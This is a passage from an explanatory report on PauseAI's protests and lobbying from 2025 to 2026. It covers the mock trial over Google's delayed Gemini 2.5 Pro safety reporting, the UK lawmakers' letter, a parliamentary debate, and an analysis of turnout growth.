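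Google said almost nothing about the safety of its best model for three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with its promise of "public transparency" about its assessments. But the promise sets no deadline, so Google again violated the intent of its commitment more clearly than the wording.

PauseAI's strongest argument is based on the promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a company's models. The words "if at all" mean that a company owes an explanation even if no government was involved. PauseAI called Google's silence an explicit violation, while Nolan and Kahn wrote that Google was "potentially" in violation.

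Google could argue that the promise calls for a general explanation of how it works with outsiders, not one for each model. *Gemini 2.5*, its longer technical report, explains how civil society and commercial groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google paid them, gave them access for several weeks and let them choose their own methods. But they tested the version released in May, not the one from March, and Google did not name them or mention governments.

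When the protesters gathered on 30 June, more than three months after the release, Google had not answered Fortune's question. On an ordinary reading, it had broken both the wording and the spirit of this promise. It answered only on 29 August, after British lawmakers had signed an open letter about the affair. A spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the same statement. TIME also established that the institute had not had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, so any testing it did came after the public had the model.

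PauseAI also accused Google of breaking two older sets of promises, a G7 code of conduct and the commitments that several AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. In the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish a report on every significant new public release more powerful than the existing frontier models. Those reports were supposed to cover its safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. The April card did not meet that description. There was no deadline here either, though, and Google had at least published an incomplete report. PauseAI made its final charge with restraint, saying that Google "appears" to have violated these promises "at least in spirit".

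PauseAI was less careful in an earlier version of the protest's sign-up page, where it wrote that Google appeared to have violated "all three sets of safety commitments". It also wrote that Google had pledged to test its models with independent evaluators before release, when Google had pledged only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Supporters who signed up early would have read these stronger claims. PauseAI later corrected its description of the pledge and added the words about spirit, which brought the page close to what Google had signed.

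Other companies were also falling short. OpenAI had published its safety report on a model called Deep Research weeks late and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Critics found that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had as little detail as Google's. But Google had released what may have been the world's most capable model without a card, and its AI division is based in London, where PauseAI had its most active group of protesters.

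### A request Google could grant

PauseAI kept the pause as its "ultimate goal" but did not ask Google for it. "Our ask is simple," PauseAI wrote, "just that Google honour the promises they've already made." It made three specific demands:

- Google should define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
- Google should publish a timeline for releasing the safety reports on all its future models.
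- For each model, Google should name the government agencies and independent groups involved in testing it, and give the exact dates of their tests.

Each demand would close a gap that the Gemini release exposed. Under PauseAI's definition, Google could not have avoided its promises by calling the model experimental. A timeline would set the deadline that the Seoul commitments lack. Naming the testers and giving dates would answer the question Google avoided when Fortune asked it.

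PauseAI had also changed its demand. On the earlier page, it asked Google to "conduct proper external testing" before releasing models. In the final version, it asked for "timely and transparent reports" on whatever testing Google did. Google could have met this demand without letting any new outsiders test its models, although it would then have had to admit that none had.

PauseAI accepted that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It argued, reasonably, that a company that could ignore its promises now would be very hard to hold to them later, when the stakes and competitive pressure would be higher. Its complaint also did not depend on anyone's forecast about extinction, since a sceptic could check the dates.

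The disadvantage is that Google could grant all three demands and carry on building more powerful models, perhaps with a better reputation. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, wrote in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that there are strong short-term incentives to water down PauseAI's demands, and that he was glad the organisation's name committed it to a strong position. He also wrote that PauseAI sometimes supports smaller measures because they make AI safer and can increase the group's influence or credibility. He gave its later open letter about Google's broken commitments as an example.

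Holly Elmore had made a similar choice in February 2024, when she focused the protest at OpenAI on its work for the Pentagon. But OpenAI had been free to rewrite its own usage policy, whereas Google had made its promises to governments. PauseAI could therefore ask Google to keep its promises without first persuading anyone that they were good.

### PauseCon

The protest came at the end of the first PauseCon, which PauseAI UK ran on behalf of the international organisation. PauseCon took place in Shoreditch, east London, on the weekend of 28 and 29 June. Volunteers trained in building local groups, using social media and organising online. They had to agree not to protest or lobby inside the venue.

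The speakers included Joep Meindertsma and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and was to speak on AI governance. The programme also listed the AI researcher David Krueger and Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. A panel of five was to discuss how to talk to the public about the risks of AI.

Miller reported that the conference brought together about 60 volunteers from around the world for the first time and gave several of them new energy. Afterwards, PauseAI's German chapter organised a petition that 150 German professors signed, and a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, decided to start and pay for a second PauseCon, in Brussels. Miller was raising money when he wrote this, and the German volunteers might have organised their petition anyway.

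PauseAI UK planned the conference and the protest together. On the event page, *PauseCon London 2025*, it told volunteers that with so many of them in one place, it would hand out flyers, recruit for the London chapter and hold its "biggest ever protest". It offered beds for up to 50 people, so it clearly expected many of them to come from outside London. Miller has since written that people sign up more readily for conferences than for protests, so PauseAI can use the first to "bootstrap" the second by asking everyone who registers to join the protest too.

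### About 60 people

PauseAI had predicted "more than 100 attendees", probably because its sign-up page at one point showed exactly 100 people going. An overview of AI protests compiled a few weeks later put turnout at about 60 but gave no source, so it is unclear whether a reporter or an organiser did the counting. The Islington Tribune covered the protest but did not estimate the size of the crowd.

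A turnout of 60 from 100 sign-ups is plausible, since PauseCon had 96 registrations and about 60 volunteers.

On 5 June 2026, Miller wrote that when he began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK "about one year ago", its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. This would contradict the overview's figure only if he meant a date after the protest on 30 June 2025, and he almost certainly meant one before it. A year before he published the remark, the protest at Google DeepMind was still more than three weeks away. He was also describing the starting point for a year of achievements, and the first one he listed was PauseCon.

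On this reading, his remark supports the higher figure. The best-documented earlier crowds were about 20 people in London and 30 to 40 in San Francisco, so a protest of 60 would have broken the record. In its September newsletter, PauseAI called this protest "the largest AI safety protest ever". That is probably true of protests in a single place, though the seven-city protest of October 2023 may have drawn more people in total.

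It is less clear how many of the protesters were local. PauseCon and the protest each drew about 60 people, so the conference could have supplied the whole crowd, though some volunteers must have gone home on the Sunday night and some Londoners who had skipped the training probably came. If about 20 Londoners came, as in May 2024 and February 2025, the other 40 were from elsewhere and had most likely come for the conference. At a guess, at least half the protesters were in London because of PauseCon.

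The turnout is therefore poor evidence that support in London had tripled since February, but it does show that PauseAI could persuade volunteers from several countries to travel to the same city and stay for a Monday protest. This was a useful change from the coordinated protests, because sixty people outside one building are more noticeable than three or four in each of 18 cities.

### The trial and the press

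PauseAI's sign-up page gave the location as King's Cross Square, a short walk from Google DeepMind's offices on Handyside Street. A mock trial suited this complaint better than most of PauseAI's others, because the protesters had a written promise, a defendant and a list of dates, while protesters warning about extinction would have to try a company for something that hasn't happened.

Loubser reported on the protest in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, published in the Islington Tribune on 4 July. Miller, one of the hosts, told her that politicians could no longer claim ignorance because the experts had "definitely" told them about the danger.

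Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress about AI, flew in from Philadelphia for the protest. He told Loubser that AI would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids" unless people quickly united to demand sensible regulation. He wanted AI companies to face the same rules as a meat packer or a hairdresser. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, said he did not want people to be frightened, but that they should be very frightened if nobody did anything.

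Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, said Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". She also said that law graduates in Germany were finding it harder to get work because firms were using AI for tasks they would once have given to beginners.

Loubser's article summarised the accusation about Google's promises in two sentences and did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or any of the three demands. Its headline was about a pause and a "stark warning", whereas headlines about the 2024 OpenAI protest had focused mainly on the protesters' narrow request. The complaint against Google was also narrow, and it was well documented, but in interviews the protesters talked mainly about extinction, regulation and work, and Loubser reported what they said.

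Business Insider also covered the protest, where campaigners complained that AI companies are "less regulated than sandwich shops". Like Bergman's hairdresser example, the comparison is an argument for regulation that anyone can follow, though it has little to do with when Google publishes its model cards.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Loubser that the company was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society", would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed, and would keep providing information to support responsible use of its models. DeepMind had not commented to the local press on Miller's two-man protest in 2023, so this time PauseAI at least got a reply. But in the statement Google neither admitted nor denied breaking its promises, and it did not respond to any of the demands.

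In September 2025, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a hunger strike outside the same offices, independently of PauseAI.

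## The lawmakers' letter to Google DeepMind and contact with politicians, August to December 2025

On 29 August 2025, sixty days after the mock trial, PauseAI UK repeated its complaint in an open letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. This time, politicians from all four nations of the United Kingdom signed the letter.

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories called the way Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They repeated the protesters' three demands: a clear definition of deployment, a timeline for safety reports, and the names and dates of outside tests.

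PauseAI UK had narrowed its case since June. The letter relied only on the promises Google made in Seoul and left out the older White House and G7 commitments. It mentioned the risk of extinction and Hassabis's own view that artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years, but it did not call for a pause, so even politicians who thought a pause absurd could sign it. The letter also contained a small mistake. It said Google's model card had appeared "a month later", but the card took 22 days.

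PauseAI UK linked the letter to a background document, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The document repeats the timeline and conclusions of the page that announced the protest, mostly word for word, but PauseAI added an introduction to AI risks for newcomers and removed the invitation to protest.

### Who signed

PauseAI UK lists 63 signatories, but TIME, Nolan in Fortune and MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) all reported 60. The likeliest explanation is that three people signed late, since TIME saw the letter before publication. The journalists may also have rounded down, as Miller did in an article that uses both figures. Excluding the two bishops on the list would still leave 61.

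The signatories were 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords (including the bishops) and 27 members of the devolved legislatures (ten from Scotland, ten from Northern Ireland and seven from Wales). Only 36 of the 63 sat in the UK Parliament, which would have to pass any British AI law. The 14 MPs were about 2% of the House of Commons. They included all four Green MPs and all four from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, but only three from Labour, the governing party.

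The list of signatories was still politically broad. It included the former Labour defence secretary Lord Browne, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. Baroness Foster, a unionist former first minister of Northern Ireland, and Gerry Carroll, a socialist member of its assembly, also signed. PauseAI UK counted more than ten parties among the signatories. Four civil society organisations also backed the letter.

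PauseAI's volunteers emailed their own MPs to ask them to sign. This is a sensible method for a small group, because an MP's office pays more attention to a constituent than to a stranger. The emails can directly explain at most the 14 signatures from MPs. Volunteers may also have written to their representatives in the devolved legislatures. Peers have no constituents, and it is unclear who approached the 22 who signed, or how many MPs received an email and did not sign.

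### What TIME found out

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing it, answering a question that Google had avoided in April. The spokesperson also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of the outside testers.

In its general statement to TIME and Fortune, Google mentioned "rigorous safety checks" by the institute but did not say when they took place. Someone who read only that statement could easily have assumed that the institute did its checks before Google released the model to the public.

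TIME's finding suggested why Google might have preferred not to answer in April, but it did not reveal another broken promise, because Google had not promised in Seoul to give any government early access. TIME also pointed out that Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days of calling it experimental. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who had signed the letter, compared this to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

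One commentator on AI safety disliked the letter for a different reason. He thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from companies using new models internally before anyone else sees them, so meeting all three demands would do little to reduce it.

The disclosure is the letter's best-supported result. Google had not answered the question for nearly five months, and did so when a magazine was about to report that 60 lawmakers were also asking it. But Google is not known to have replied to the signatories or accepted any of their demands.

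### Early access to Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, less than twelve weeks after the letter. Miller later wrote that Google had "notably" given the institute access to this model before deployment. He did not say the letter was the reason, though an automatic summary posted under his article attributed that claim to him.

In the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Pichai and the heads of Google's AI division said they had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" (the AI Security Institute). They named the same three outside testers and referred readers to a model card. Google called Gemini 3 Pro a "preview", but this time it did not delay the model card.

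| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 22 days after release | Available at release |
| UK institute's access | After release | Before release, according to Google |
| Outside testers named | Five months after release, to TIME | At release |
| Exact dates of outside tests | Not given | Not given |

Google had still only partly met the third demand. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a detailed account of the model's dangerous capabilities, describes outside tests on several kinds of risk but attributes them all to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)". The report states that these groups tested an earlier version similar to the final one, but gives no dates for the tests. Readers cannot tell which tests, if any, the institute carried out.

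In January 2026 an MP asked whether Google's rivals had given the institute the same early access as it had to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament, an independent website that republishes parliamentary records. In a factsheet the month before, the government had said only that the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, so the claim of early access to Gemini 3 Pro relies on Google's own statement.

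Google had other reasons to share the model. Writing for the company, Isaac and Larter (2025) said in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that it had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The institute, while still called the AI Safety Institute, had also reported several tests before deployment, on models from companies it did not name. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been an exception, and sharing Gemini 3 Pro may have been a return to normal practice.

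On 11 December, 23 days after the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Isaac and Larter announced a new research agreement with the institute, under which Google would share models, data and ideas. The two sides were therefore very probably negotiating while Google prepared the model for release, and it would have been awkward for the company to withhold its best model from the institute then.

Google's competitors were also giving the institute early access. Anthropic gave it an early snapshot of a model on 22 September, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) review of companies' safety practices. There was also more to test in Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of the 12 hardest problems in one of Google's sets of cyberattack exercises. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six.

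The letter could still have helped, for instance by strengthening the position of people at Google who already wanted earlier testing. The most useful evidence would be the date Google agreed to share the model. If that was before 29 August, the letter cannot have been the cause. A list of the Gemini models that the institute received early would also help, because the letter would look more important if Google had regularly withheld models than if it had done so once. Google or the institute could settle the matter by explaining why Google changed its practice. Failing that, PauseAI would have a good claim to some credit if Google started publishing exact testing dates for each model, because that was an unusual request.

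### The Westminster Hall debate

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for an hour and a half in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the House of Commons. Debates there let members raise an issue and "receive a response from a government minister", according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament.

MPs cannot vote on the subject of a Westminster Hall debate. At the end they agreed to the motion "That this House has considered AI safety", which did not commit the government to any action. The debate did require a minister to listen to the MPs' arguments and answer on the record.

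Miller says PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. The Hansard transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2025) supports part of this. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who had secured the debate, opened it by thanking Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI, among others, for their help in preparing. He also encouraged all MPs to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them. He did not say whose idea the debate was or who had written his speech.

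In it, Mohamed said that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies". Campaigners at the June protest had said much the same. PauseAI may have given him the line, but the comparison was popular among AI safety campaigners and he could have heard it elsewhere.

Mohamed had signed the letter to Hassabis. Miller wrote that "several" of the MPs who signed it later spoke in the debate, but the transcript shows only two of the fourteen speaking, Mohamed and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru. An MP also mentioned a deepfake video of George Freeman, who had signed the letter but did not speak.

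Mohamed quoted Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell on the danger of losing control of AI. He complained that the institute relied on companies' good will, and asked for an AI bill and perhaps a parliamentary committee on AI. Nobody asked for a pause by name, but Lake came closer to PauseAI's central demand by calling for a global prohibition on superintelligence "until we can understand and control it". He also asked the government to bring the United States and China together at a new safety summit. He thought the summits since Bletchley Park had put economic growth first, and PauseAI had made a similar complaint before the Paris summit.

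Nobody mentioned the letter or Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro either. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who had not signed the letter, came closest when she said that she did not "completely agree" with the government that AI companies were keeping to international agreements. She asked for compulsory evaluations of frontier models before release, which would go further than the letter.

Most of the other speakers, who had three minutes each, talked about harms that people already face: chatbots that give dangerous advice to children, deepfake pornography, fraud, bias against women and the unpaid use of novelists' work. Mark Sewards described the AI copy of himself that he had built to answer constituents and had just shut down because checking its conversations added to his work. Sarah Russell noticed people from ControlAI, another campaign group, in the public gallery.

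Speaking for the Conservatives, Ben Spencer rejected the idea behind PauseAI's treaty. He said it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to think that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI, and that Britain therefore had to develop its own capabilities quickly. PauseAI usually answers that governments could enforce a treaty by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which come from very few companies, but no one made that argument in the debate.

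Narayan, the minister, was answering his first Westminster Hall debate. He said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it, under existing laws such as those on data protection and equality. He praised the institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and said the government was looking at what more it could do about chatbots. Several MPs had asked when the promised AI bill would come, and he replied that the government does "not speculate on legislation". He answered Lake's call for a prohibition and a summit only with a general account of Britain's work with its allies.

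This was weaker than the government's position in the summer. On 8 July another minister, Feryal Clark, told an MP who asked about compulsory testing that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. Between July and December PauseAI UK gained access to MPs, but the law it wanted became less likely.

### The protest's part

There is no evidence that any of the 63 signatories had heard of the June protest. Six of them supplied statements for the letter's web page, all about Google's promises or the testing of AI systems, and none mentioned the protest. TIME did not mention it in its story, nor did any MP in the debate. Miller's review of PauseAI UK's year lists the letter and the debate among the group's achievements but leaves out the protest.

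An MP had already asked on 24 June, six days before the mock trial, whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about keeping its Seoul commitments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The question about compulsory testing that Clark answered in July dates from 30 June, the day of the protest. Two more questions followed on 2 July, one about Google that named Gemini 2.5 Pro and one about the other companies that had made promises in Seoul. Clark answered both questions about Google in the same words, saying that the government expected companies "to stand by their agreements". PauseAI's supporters may have prompted some of these questions, but there is no evidence that they did.

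The emails have a much clearer connection to the letter, because they asked MPs for a specific thing and 14 MPs did it. The debate depended on personal contact with Mohamed and on written briefings. The protest probably served as preparation, since PauseAI had to work out its complaint and demands for the mock trial and could then reuse them. The training conference that weekend may also have encouraged some volunteers to write to their MPs. But journalists had already set out the case against Google in April, and PauseAI UK could have written the same letter without holding a protest.

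In October, PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament for MPs and peers. The film, by Michaël Trazzi, one of September's hunger strikers, was about SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill that failed. In the December debate, Shockat Adam, who had not signed the letter, cited the bill as a warning about what lobbyists can do. It is not known whether he had seen the film.

There is much less evidence that PauseAI's other chapters had contact with officials in this period. The German professors' petition followed PauseCon and the London protest, but Miller gives no date for it and does not say whether any official received it. Meindertsma's attempt in May 2023 to combine a protest with a meeting at the European Commission was unsuccessful. Miller also reports meetings with members of the European Parliament, but these came after a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026.

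## Turnout and press coverage compared across the protests

Turnout and press coverage are the best evidence about the protests themselves, as opposed to the letter and the debate that followed. The table compares nine protests from 2023 to 2025. It omits most of the summer 2023 protests because almost nothing is known about their size, and PauseAI does not count the one at Meta as officially its own.

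| Date | Cities | Largest documented turnout | Target | Demand | Main outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 | 2, London (reporter) | Google DeepMind | General warning about AI | Camden New Journal |
| 23 May 2023 | 1 | 5, Brussels (reporter) | Microsoft | An international summit | Politico |
| 29 September 2023 | 1 | Unknown, San Francisco | Meta | Stop publishing model weights | IEEE Spectrum |
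| 21 October 2023 | 7 planned | 30 to 40, San Francisco (participant) | Governments, before the Bletchley summit | Ban on building superintelligence | Local London press |
| 1 November 2023 | 1 | No count at the time, Bletchley | The summit | Immediate, indefinite pause | Islington Tribune, New Scientist |
| 12 February 2024 | 1 | "Dozens", San Francisco (reporter) | OpenAI | End work with the Pentagon; a pause | VentureBeat, Bloomberg |
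| 13 May 2024 | 14 | About 20, London (two reporters) | Governments, before the Seoul summit; OpenAI | A pause and an international agency | TIME, Wired, KQED |
| 7–11 February 2025 | 18 planned | About 20, London (local paper) | The Paris summit | Put safety first; work on treaties | The Age, Westminster Extra |
| 30 June 2025 | 1 | About 60, London (counter unknown) | Google DeepMind | Keep promises on testing | Business Insider, Islington Tribune |

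For May 2024 the table leaves aside ABC7's less credible "dozens" in San Francisco.

Every protest with a known turnout drew fewer than 100 people. No report mentions an arrest at any of the nine protests, which fits PauseAI's rule against breaking the law.

London has the most complete turnout record, with press counts from 2023, 2024 and 2025. San Francisco's three figures all come from a seven-month period. Miller says that London "has consistently hosted larger protests than any other city in the world", but the known figures support this only from May 2024. Before that, the largest recorded crowds were in San Francisco, though nobody published a count for London in October 2023.

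PauseAI's protests grew from seven cities to fourteen and then to eighteen, while the largest crowd in any one city fell from 30 or 40 people to about 20 and stayed there. The additional cities may still have increased total turnout.

Attendance is "always strongly correlated with the work spent organising", according to Miller, and a protest in Oslo gives the London organisers no extra help, so there is little reason to expect it to raise turnout in London. The organiser of a larger American protest, which PauseAI did not run, made a similar point in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Despite all the flyers, "virtually everyone was there because they had a personal connection" to someone else who was going. The organiser compared it to getting people to come and see your band at the local bar. Most of that crowd had stayed away from earlier protests such as PauseAI's,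 and the organiser could only guess that timing and branding had made the difference.

The effect of target and demand on turnout is harder to assess. The two largest crowds outside a single company, at OpenAI in 2024 and Google DeepMind in 2025, were both at protests over a narrow complaint. But Elmore had planned the OpenAI protest before she had a narrow complaint to make, and much of the DeepMind crowd probably came from PauseCon.

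### The King's Cross march of February 2026

PauseAI UK's next big protest was on 28 February 2026. It organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with the harm AI already does, and several smaller groups. They walked from OpenAI's London office past Meta and Google DeepMind to Google. PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause "in principle". It explained on its event page that this meant agreeing to stop if every other developer stopped too and independent auditors checked that they had. Demis Hassabis had already told an interviewer that he would support such a pause.

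In its press release, PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 at the peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. One marcher independently guessed 300 but thought anything from 200 to 500 was plausible.

Other figures are much further apart. In The Spectator, Evans's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026) reported 100 activists at the opening rally of what was evidently the same march. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer for the climate group remembered "thousands". Evans was describing only the start, but "thousands" is very hard to reconcile with the organisers' own figures.

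Miller later said that PauseAI UK's figures usually reflect the largest number of people present at one time. This was its first crowd too big for anyone to see all at once, so he considered even the 300 "highly uncertain". The 300 is still the right figure to compare with the earlier ones, because the 500 includes people who came and went.

Miller estimated that about half the marchers, or 150 people, had come for PauseAI. He thought that was slightly low, since many people had come for both groups. Another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would leave PauseAI with 75. PauseAI's page had 227 sign-ups. In June 2025, about 60 people came from 100 sign-ups, and the same rate would give roughly 136 here, which is closer to Miller's estimate.

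The 300 marchers in 2026 came from a coalition, so comparing all of them with PauseAI's earlier crowds exaggerates PauseAI's growth. Many had not come to call for a pause. Marchers often talked to Transformer's reporter about data centres and their water use. Three picture-book makers brought a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", and one guest speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. Miller had argued in 2024 for marching with people like these.

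### Does attendance double every seven months?

In June 2026 Miller wrote that PauseAI UK's protests had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, with attendance doubling about every seven months. If so, the turnout at any later date should be:

starting turnout × 2^(months since the start ÷ 7)

PauseAI's London protests drew about 20 people in both May 2024 and February 2025. If turnout had doubled every seven months, about 49 people would have come in February (20 × 2^(9/7)).

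For June 2025, thirteen and a half months after the start, the formula gives 76. The best available figure is about 60, but it is uncertain. Transformer recalled "just a few dozen people", and a reader of Miller's article suggested 75 at one point and 40 at another. For February 2026, after twenty-one and a half months, the formula gives 168, which is close to PauseAI's estimated half of the march but far below the total turnout.

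The result depends heavily on the starting point. The next table shows the formula's result for five starting points, along with the doubling times that would lead to a crowd of 150 or 300 in February 2026.

| Starting point | Seven-month prediction for February 2026 | Doubling time if 150 came | Doubling time if 300 came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people, May 2023 | 54 | 5.3 months | 4.6 months |
| About 20, November 2023 | 317 | 9.6 months | 7.1 months |
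| About 20, May 2024 | 168 | 7.4 months | 5.5 months |
| About 20, February 2025 | 70 | 4.3 months | 3.2 months |
| About 60, June 2025 | 132 | 6.0 months | 3.4 months |

The first row begins with Miller and Alistair Stewart outside DeepMind. The November 2023 figure comes from Michael's reading of Miller's data and presumably refers to Bletchley Park.

Miller's seven-month doubling time fits best with a start in November 2023 and a final crowd of 300, which includes Pull the Plug's marchers as well as PauseAI's. With a final crowd of 150, the doubling time from the same start is nearly ten months, while a start in May 2024 gives about seven. Other choices of start date and crowd count could easily produce a faster or slower rate.

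Michael made much the same objection, and Miller called his comments "basically valid". Miller had meant only that the protests were growing at an increasing rate, not that seven months was an exact number. He said turnout was low in February 2025 because he had been busy and had done far less organising. That explanation is reasonable, but it contradicts his statement in PauseAI's press release for the march that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last".

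His explanation also suggests that more organising could account for much of the rise in turnout. Turnout was flat from late 2023 to early 2025, then rose steeply at about the time Miller began spending most of his working hours on the chapter. PauseAI also held a PauseCon in the same month as each of the two larger protests. If organising did drive much of the rise, turnout will keep doubling only with still more organising.

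The sign-ups are the best evidence for Miller's rate because they exclude people who registered with Pull the Plug. They rose from about 100 in June 2025 to 227 eight months later, a doubling time of just under seven months, though this estimate is based on only two data points.

Miller describes a march of a million people as one way PauseAI UK might succeed. Even if the rate held, growing from 300 to a million would take almost twelve doublings, or nearly seven years. Michael calculated that the trend would bring about 10,000 people by February 2029, a hundredth of the million. In Miller's scenario, people suddenly take to the streets after a "warning shot", an AI catastrophe that they survive, so it doesn't depend on steady doubling. Michael put the chance of a big enough warning shot at 10%, and Miller at 30%.

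### September to December 2026

Interest in PauseAI jumped in September 2026 after reports of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction. Campaigners protested outside Downing Street on Tuesday, 15 September. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported a surge of support over the previous fortnight. Miller told Foot that PauseAI had grown "pretty steadily" for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Foot did not say how many people attended the protest.

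PauseAI also held a rally in Berlin that week, after the heads of large AI companies warned about superintelligence. It was one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). The article's full headline is about why so few people take to the streets over their worries about AI. PauseAI had already listed Berlin among its protests in May 2024 and February 2025. If those protests took place, they probably attracted very little notice.

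A rally on 21 November may have been far larger. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an Auton AI News web article, put attendance at around 1,000 and said PauseAI had called the rally its largest to date. Mills mentioned it only as background to a different march and did not say which city it was in or who counted the crowd. There is no known report of the rally from an established newspaper or broadcaster.

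The date does fit Miller's plans. In June he hoped to hold a conference in London within six months, with a protest at least twice the size of February's, and the rally may have been that protest. The seven-month formula, starting again from 20 people in May 2024, gives about 400 for 21 November, so a crowd of 1,000 would be well ahead of the trend. A crowd that size would also have come after September's news, so it would be a poor test of whether the earlier growth was steady. Until a reporter's count or a detailed account from the organisers is found, the figure of 1,000 is best treated as a claim, probably PauseAI's own.

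At the next march, on 5 December, hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills named Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug as the organisers, but not PauseAI. The march reused February's name, but in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug asked for regulation and democratic oversight and did not mention a pause. Pull the Plug could evidently help to draw a crowd without PauseAI, which is another reason not to attribute all of February's turnout to PauseAI.

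### Which protests reached the international press

Larger protests did not reliably get more press coverage. Politico covered a protest of five people in Brussels. TIME and Wired both sent reporters to a protest of about 20 people in London in May 2024, but a protest of about the same size nine months later got only a short item in a local weekly. PauseAI's largest known protest before 2026 drew about 60 people at DeepMind, and its only known coverage was in Business Insider and a local paper.

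Novelty explains some of the difference in press coverage. The Brussels protest and the protest in thirteen countries were both new. But the October 2023 protest was PauseAI's first in several cities at once and probably its biggest until then, and only London's local press is known to have covered it.

Press coverage fits somewhat better with whether a protest was connected to current news. The protests in Brussels in 2023, at OpenAI in February 2024 and before the Seoul summit all were, whereas the complaint against Google was three months old when protesters held a mock trial of the company. The exceptions are the protests at the Bletchley and Paris summits, which were highly topical but had to compete with the summits for reporters' attention.

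The King's Cross march had the advantages of size and novelty, and Miller lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered it. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated the AI news that week, and a PauseAI volunteer thought this had reduced the march's coverage. The title of Evans's article suggests that some of the attention was unwelcome.

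In 2023, a protester in Brussels carried a placard objecting to a 10% risk of extinction. By September 2026, PauseAI's argument was appearing in the news. An Anthropic researcher had warned that the risk within a decade was above 10%, and IBTimes UK put the figure in the headline of its report on the Downing Street protest, *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

There are few protests to compare, and AI has been in the news almost every week since 2023, so it is easy to find a connection between press coverage and other AI news afterwards. The most informative comparison is between the London protests of May 2024 and February 2025, because the city and organisation were the same and the crowds were nearly the same size. Turnout is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in coverage, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of novelty from that of timing, because both had changed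 by the second protest.

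## What organisers say the protests achieved

Before the June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind, PauseAI UK told volunteers that the protest would help the group grow and attract the attention of the public, the press and British politicians. PauseAI's organisers have made much the same claims about protests in general, and also say that protests make existing volunteers more committed.

### Recruits

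PauseAI began with one founder in May 2023. By mid-2026, according to Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, it had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer every month. The French chapter alone had over a hundred paying members.

The number of groups is a little uncertain. In September 2025 PauseAI reported chapters in 13 countries. Later that year it announced new groups in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India, but gave the new total as 15 rather than 17, so it had either counted some of the four already or lost others. Da Rui and Fournes write that early groups sometimes ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. They also wrote in 2026 that PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia yet, although it had announced the Indian group the year before.

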